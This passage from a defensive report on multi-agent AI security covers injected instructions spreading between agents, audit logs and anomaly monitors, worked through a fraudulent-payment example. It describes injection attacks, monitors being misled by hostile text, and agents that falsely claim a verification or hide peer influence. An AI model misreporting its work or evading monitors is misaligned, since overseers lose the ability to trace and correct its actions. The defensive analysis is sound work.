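The fraudster in the payments example needs only one payment request, and any rate limit loose enough for the payments agent to do its job will allow that request. *Mind the Web* notes that rate limiting "may not prevent a single high-impact action".

A limit of two messages a minute also leaves room for patient attackers, who can still send 2,880 a day. *AgentWorm* found that allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised success rates by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Capping the number of attempts per recipient would address this better than only spacing them out. An attacker can also divide the traffic among many agents or newly created sub-agents. Sub-agents should therefore draw on their parent's allowance, and the company should cap the total number of messages for each task and each owner.

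### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a rate limit or a hop limit reduces the spread of injected instructions among agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues varied the warnings, the setting, the agents' tasks and the way messages arrived, but not how many messages an agent could send. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models harmful behavior as an epidemic, says that contact rates, containment and spread over several hops still need to be studied in experiments on groups of agents.

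*TodyComm* (2026), the closest test, capped fan-out by limiting each of six agents to one or two connections for sending or receiving. When four of the six were hostile, a limit of one substantially improved the group's accuracy, and a limit of two helped less. But the hostile agents were trying to spoil answers to questions, not to spread instructions. The system had also learned which connections to use, so the cap may not account for all of the improvement.

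A direct test would run the same spreading message through the same agents with different burst sizes, refill rates and hop limits, with and without someone removing affected agents. It would count the agents reached in total, the harmful actions taken and the legitimate messages delayed by the limits. Until someone runs it, the case for rate limits rests on arithmetic that guarantees the cap on messages but otherwise depends on guesses about p and how quickly staff respond.

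## What per-message audit logs can show

After a fraudulent payment, a company needs to know which message led to it, where that message's content came from, and which other agents received the message. Unlike a cap on messages, a per-message audit log can show this if it records every message with its sender, receiver, cause and outcome, and if no agent can alter it.

Most payment software already keeps a log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that such logs typically record only that a payment went through and don't connect it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task was delegated. At the company in the payments example, the log would show the fraudulent transfer as a valid payment by an authorised agent, like every other entry.

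### Three entries for the payments example

The table gives three entries, with invented details, for the version of the fraud in which nobody had set up the checks.

| Field | Entry 101 | Entry 102 | Entry 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:02 | 09:14:31 | 09:15:07 |
| Verified sender | Mail agent | Invoice agent | Payments agent |
| Receiver | Invoice agent | Payments agent | Bank's software |
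| Hash of content | 7c1e… | b40a… | e93d… |
| Caused by | Email E-58 | Entry 101 | Entry 102 |
| Task and principal | T-7, pay invoices, for the company | T-7, for the company | T-7, for the company |
| Sources read | E-58 (outside) | Entry 101, invoice 4417 | Entry 102 |
| Policy decision | Allowed: known sender | Allowed: known sender | Allowed: under £50,000 |
| Result | Delivered | Delivered | £8,400 sent to new account |

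An investigator starts with the transfer in entry 103 and follows the "caused by" fields back to entry 102, entry 101 and then the email. This takes three look-ups, without comparing any wording. Searching forwards from the email finds whatever else it affected, such as the reporting agent's message to staff or a second payment into the same account.

The policy decision in entry 103 also shows that the software checked the amount but did not compare the account number with the supplier register, which is the gap to fix.

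Kühlewind and Birkholz propose similar fields. Each of their sample records has an ID for the whole workflow and another for the event that led to it, and records of actions also name the user on whose behalf the agent acted. Separate records cover changes to an agent's permissions. An auditor who replays these in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, which would matter if someone had raised the payments agent's limit an hour before the fraud.

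### Why conversation logs lose the trail

A transcript of each agent's conversations may not be enough to trace a fraud. The mail agent's transcript ends with its note to the invoice agent, and the payments agent's transcript begins with a request from the invoice agent. Searching all the transcripts for the fraudster's wording may find nothing after the first hop, as with the go-between in Microsoft's tests.

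Timing alone doesn't reliably show which message led to a payment request. On a busy day, the mail agent may send dozens of messages before each request, and any of them could be its source. The software around the invoice agent has to record the link when the agent sends the request, while it still holds everything the model has just read, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the link later from the text.

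Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins face the same problem. They turn system logs into a graph of files, programs and network connections, then trace causes backwards through it. *SherAgent* (2026) notes that methods which rely on an unbroken graph stall when a link is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that a log for agents must preserve ordered chains of causes, because the harm comes from a sequence of actions.

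Some designs still don't record which message caused another. The sample log entry in Microsoft's *AgentMesh Wire Protocol* (2026), a draft specification for encrypted messages between agents, includes the sender, recipient, message ID, session ID, policy decision and time. It has no field for the earlier message that caused the logged one, and Microsoft lists the lack of correlation across a workflow as a known limitation.

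A log should also record what each agent read, not only what it wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked language models to name the component responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable. With complete records, the best method that worked from the records alone named the right component 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were removed.

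They also reviewed 184 failures from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an earlier benchmark whose logs contain only agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of these failures. These were ordinary task failures, but inputs probably matter at least as much after an injection, because the attack arrives in what an agent reads.

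### Who writes the log, and how changes come to light

Agents can't be trusted to write their own logs. In Microsoft's tests, one agent claimed to have completed a verification, but the system's logs did not support the claim. The agents in Check Point's experiment never mentioned their teammates' influence. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore separate the log store from the agent and have each tool or service record requests as they arrive, whatever the agent reports. A hub is another natural place for the log, and AG2 keeps an append-only log in its hub.

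A payment can also be missing from the log if the payments agent's software sends the money and crashes before writing the entry. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that stores the evidence before the action takes effect, and its developers tested it by killing the process that writes the log.

Append-only storage lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. Hash chaining reveals whether someone has got around that restriction. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

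h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

If someone changes the account number in entry 103, the entry's hash no longer matches the stored one. If they also replace the stored hash, it no longer matches the copy recorded in entry 104. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a program recalculates the whole chain from a fixed starting value and reports the first mismatch.

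An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can still change an entry and recalculate every later hash, and one who deletes the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *KYA* (2026) uses a keyed hash, which nobody can recalculate without a secret key. This stops most intruders, but not the operator who holds the key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the same organisation as the agents still requires trust in that organisation.

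*Janus* doesn't detect a compromised logger either, but it lists known remedies, such as having independent witnesses sign the log or publishing its hashes. The company could email the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour. If anyone later rewrote or deleted older entries, the log would no longer match the auditor's hashes.

None of this makes an entry true. If the software records the wrong cause for a message, the chain will faithfully preserve the mistake.

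### When a message has many possible sources

The example is tidy because each agent read one suspicious thing. Suppose instead that the mail agent had 40 emails in its context when it wrote to the invoice agent. The software knows that all 40 were there, but not which of them shaped the message. If every message draws on m earlier ones, the number of possible sources h hops back can reach:

m^h

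Tracing a message back through two hops, with 40 inputs at each, can produce up to 1,600 possible paths. The software could require the agent to name its source, but a manipulated agent might name the wrong one. It is safer to log every input as a possible cause, as *Airlock* does by default, and let investigators narrow the list.

In a fraud over bank details, the source is usually easy to find because the false account number probably appears in only one email. If an agent has reworded an instruction, investigators have nothing so specific to search for. They can then rerun the agent without one of the inputs and see whether it still writes the same message, though a model's output can vary between runs even with identical inputs. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' tests, being able to rerun parts of a failed task raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step only from 30 to 33 per cent.

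An agent may also act on a note it saved earlier, as one did some 46 hours after an attack. Tracing such an action requires separate log entries for saving the note and reading it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, reports that agents misattribute facts and invent authority when plain-text notes lose their sources.

Knowing the cause also doesn't settle who was at fault. Chen, Wang and colleagues' definition assigns the failure to a later step if the agent there was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If the payments agent's software was supposed to check the register, the decisive failure was that missed check, even though the email started the fraud. Experts who applied this definition independently reached only moderate to substantial agreement on which step failed. *DoVer* (2025) found similar uncertainty in the older benchmark's answers. On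 14 cases with a disputed answer, GPT-4o matched the benchmark's choice of step 24 per cent of the time and GPT-5 only 7 per cent, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Anyone who uses a model to read a company's logs, as METR did at OpenAI, should have the model cite the ID of a log entry for each finding. Code can confirm that the entries exist, and a person can check that they support the findings. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) argues for this kind of check because a model can reach the right conclusion without evidence for it.

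### Spotting trouble in the traffic

The same log can raise an alarm while an attack is still going on. Code can look for four simple patterns:

- An unexpected recipient is an agent that the sender has never written to before, or has no reason to.
- A burst is a sudden rise in an agent's messages compared with its usual rate for that kind of task.
- A cycle appears when the chain of causes returns to an agent that has already handled the request. One return may be an ordinary answer to a question, so the alarm might wait for the third.
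- Repeated content shows up as the same hash in message after message.

These rules would probably have flagged the forwarding chain at Microsoft. They would miss the bank-details fraud, because the invoice agent wrote only once, to its usual recipient, and the request was new.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds two more signs that appear only across many messages: repeated probing for personal information and odd patterns of agents joining and leaving. It suggests running fast rules first, then using a language model for slower analysis of whatever passes them.

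### SentinelAgent and its two case studies

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, turn the log into a graph. Each agent or tool is a node, and each message or tool call is an edge with a time and its content. Before the agents start work, the monitor draws every interaction the system allows. It then adds what actually happens and looks for problems at three levels:

- At a node, it checks whether an agent or tool is behaving within its role.
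- On an edge, it checks whether a message contains an injection or changes a task without authority.
- Along a path, it compares the sequence of steps with a library of known attacks.

Language models do much of the checking at nodes and on edges. When a path looks suspicious, the monitor rechecks everything along it with a stricter threshold. If the monitor still finds nothing wrong, it refers the path to a person.

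He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose system. In one attack on the email assistant, a message posing as a notice from the personnel department got the assistant to forward a malicious link. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing and got an answer from the user's calendar. The monitor detected both, but it had to examine the content and the tool calls as well as the path, because genuine emails follow the same path.

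Two case studies of attacks the researchers staged themselves can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms at a working company. The researchers chose not to treat every unfamiliar path as an attack because that would cause too many false alarms, and they had experts revise the list of attack paths. They also acknowledge that hostile text can mislead the monitor, which is itself a language model.

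### How often the alarms are false

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared two graph-based detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, with its own method, AcMAS. The table gives the share of healthy agents that each detector wrongly flagged, across five sets of attacks.

| Detector | Agents take turns in rounds | Agents act whenever work arrives |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 20–26% | 45–50% |
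| BlindGuard | 30–35% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 4–6% | 5–7% |

The graph-based detectors are built for agents that act in regular rounds. Agents in a company act when an email or a request comes in, and under that condition the two detectors flagged about half of the healthy agents. Xu and colleagues ran these competing detectors themselves, and the results varied widely between runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

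AcMAS uses a model's internal activations rather than the graph. It reads them as the agent finishes a response and measures how far they lie from the average for normal work. Like Ye and colleagues' probes, it needs access to the model's internals, so it rarely suits a company that rents a commercial model. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker shifts the activations gradually.

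Even a low rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, and one message in 1,000 is an attack. The chance that a given alarm is real is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

About 98 per cent of the alarms would be false. Staff could check 50 alarms a month, but software that shut down an agent at every alarm would do serious damage. When G-Safeguard isolated suspected agents in one test, the share of tasks completed fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

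Other published results are less useful for estimating false alarms. Paul and Nandy's figure for anomaly detection counts the attacks that were caught. The test in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) always labels the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, so it would wrongly flag three agents in a network with no attackers.

*PropGuard* (2026) gives a worked example with eight agents, three of them hostile. The detector identified all three and flagged no other agents. But by the last round, some deceived agents had risk scores as high as 0.93, close to the attackers' 1.0. For this reason, the detector gives priority to the earliest suspicious messages, which it could not do without reliable timestamps in the log.

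### Acting on the record

A log does not stop an attack, because by the time someone reads the entry recording a payment, the money has gone. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their records for use after the event, and live enforcement is outside their scope. The published trace of the Magentic-One attack ends with a file already uploaded to the attacker's server.

A log can help prevent harm if software reads it before acting. When the payments agent proposes the transfer, code can follow the links back from entry 102 to the outside email and hold the payment, as it would for a message marked as untrusted. Alarms for bursts and cycles can also trigger a circuit breaker. AG2's hub already checks every ten seconds for missing acknowledgements and late replies, which would catch a stalled agent but not a fraud.

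After a loss, staff can use the same links to decide which agents to quarantine, and can ask the bank to recall the payment.

### Private data and growing volume

A log of every message contains salaries, medical appointments and whatever else people tell their agents. It may be the company's most sensitive data store. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash in the shared log and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control, or encrypting it so that only a named auditor can read it. They warn that even records without content reveal who dealt with whom and when, and that an ID shared across services lets others track a user's activity.

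A hash may not hide a short, predictable message, because someone who has the hash could try every possible message until one matches. An eight-digit account number, for example, has only 100 million possible values. A keyed hash prevents such guessing and still lets the software detect exact repeats.

The company could keep message content for a few months and the rest of each entry for years. If the chain covers a hash of the content instead of the content itself, deleting the content on schedule leaves the chain intact. Deleting it after a day or two would be too soon, since an agent can act on a planted instruction long after receiving it. The company should also log access to the records, and the staff who run the agents shouldn't be the only people able to read or delete them.

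Audit logs grow large mostly because software stores the same messages repeatedly. If it saves an agent's full context at every step, a conversation of n equally long messages produces n(n + 1) ÷ 2 stored messages, or 5,050 for a conversation of 100. Saving each message once and referring to it by its hash reduces this to 100. The amount of reading is harder to reduce, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI.

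### Logging encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and receiver read a message, so it hides the content from a central logger as well as from anyone who breaks into the server in between. In Microsoft's wire protocol, the relay can still read the sender, recipient, message ID, time and size. A logger can use these to find unexpected recipients and bursts of messages, but not repeated content, because each message has its own key and identical texts look different once encrypted.

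Microsoft's answer is to have the sender's software check and log each message before encrypting it, and the receiver's software do the same after decrypting it. The company can then compare the two sets of entries, and any message that appears in only one needs explaining.

In the draft, however, the check on receipt gets only the sender, the recipient and a hash of the text. It can use the hash to recognise an exact copy of a known bad message, but not to compare an account number with the supplier register. A company using the protocol for payments would have to pass the decrypted fields to its own policy check. It would also have to protect the endpoint software, since an attacker who controls both machines can falsify both log entries.

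### What law and standards require

According to *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format submitted to the IETF, the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. A company therefore first has to establish whether its agents count as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the duties for high-risk systems have moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

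Rules on payments and accounts may matter sooner. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act as examples of rules that require financial transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. If the log recorded only "payment executed", it would be hard to show that the company had authorised the £8,400 transfer.

No agreed technical standard yet specifies the details. Sharif's format requires fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a trust level, and links the records with hashes. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' conversations, compares the logging requirements of several compliance frameworks. Like Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, both formats are drafts of a kind that anyone may submit. Their authors can still change them, so a company that adopts one today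 may have to convert its logs later.
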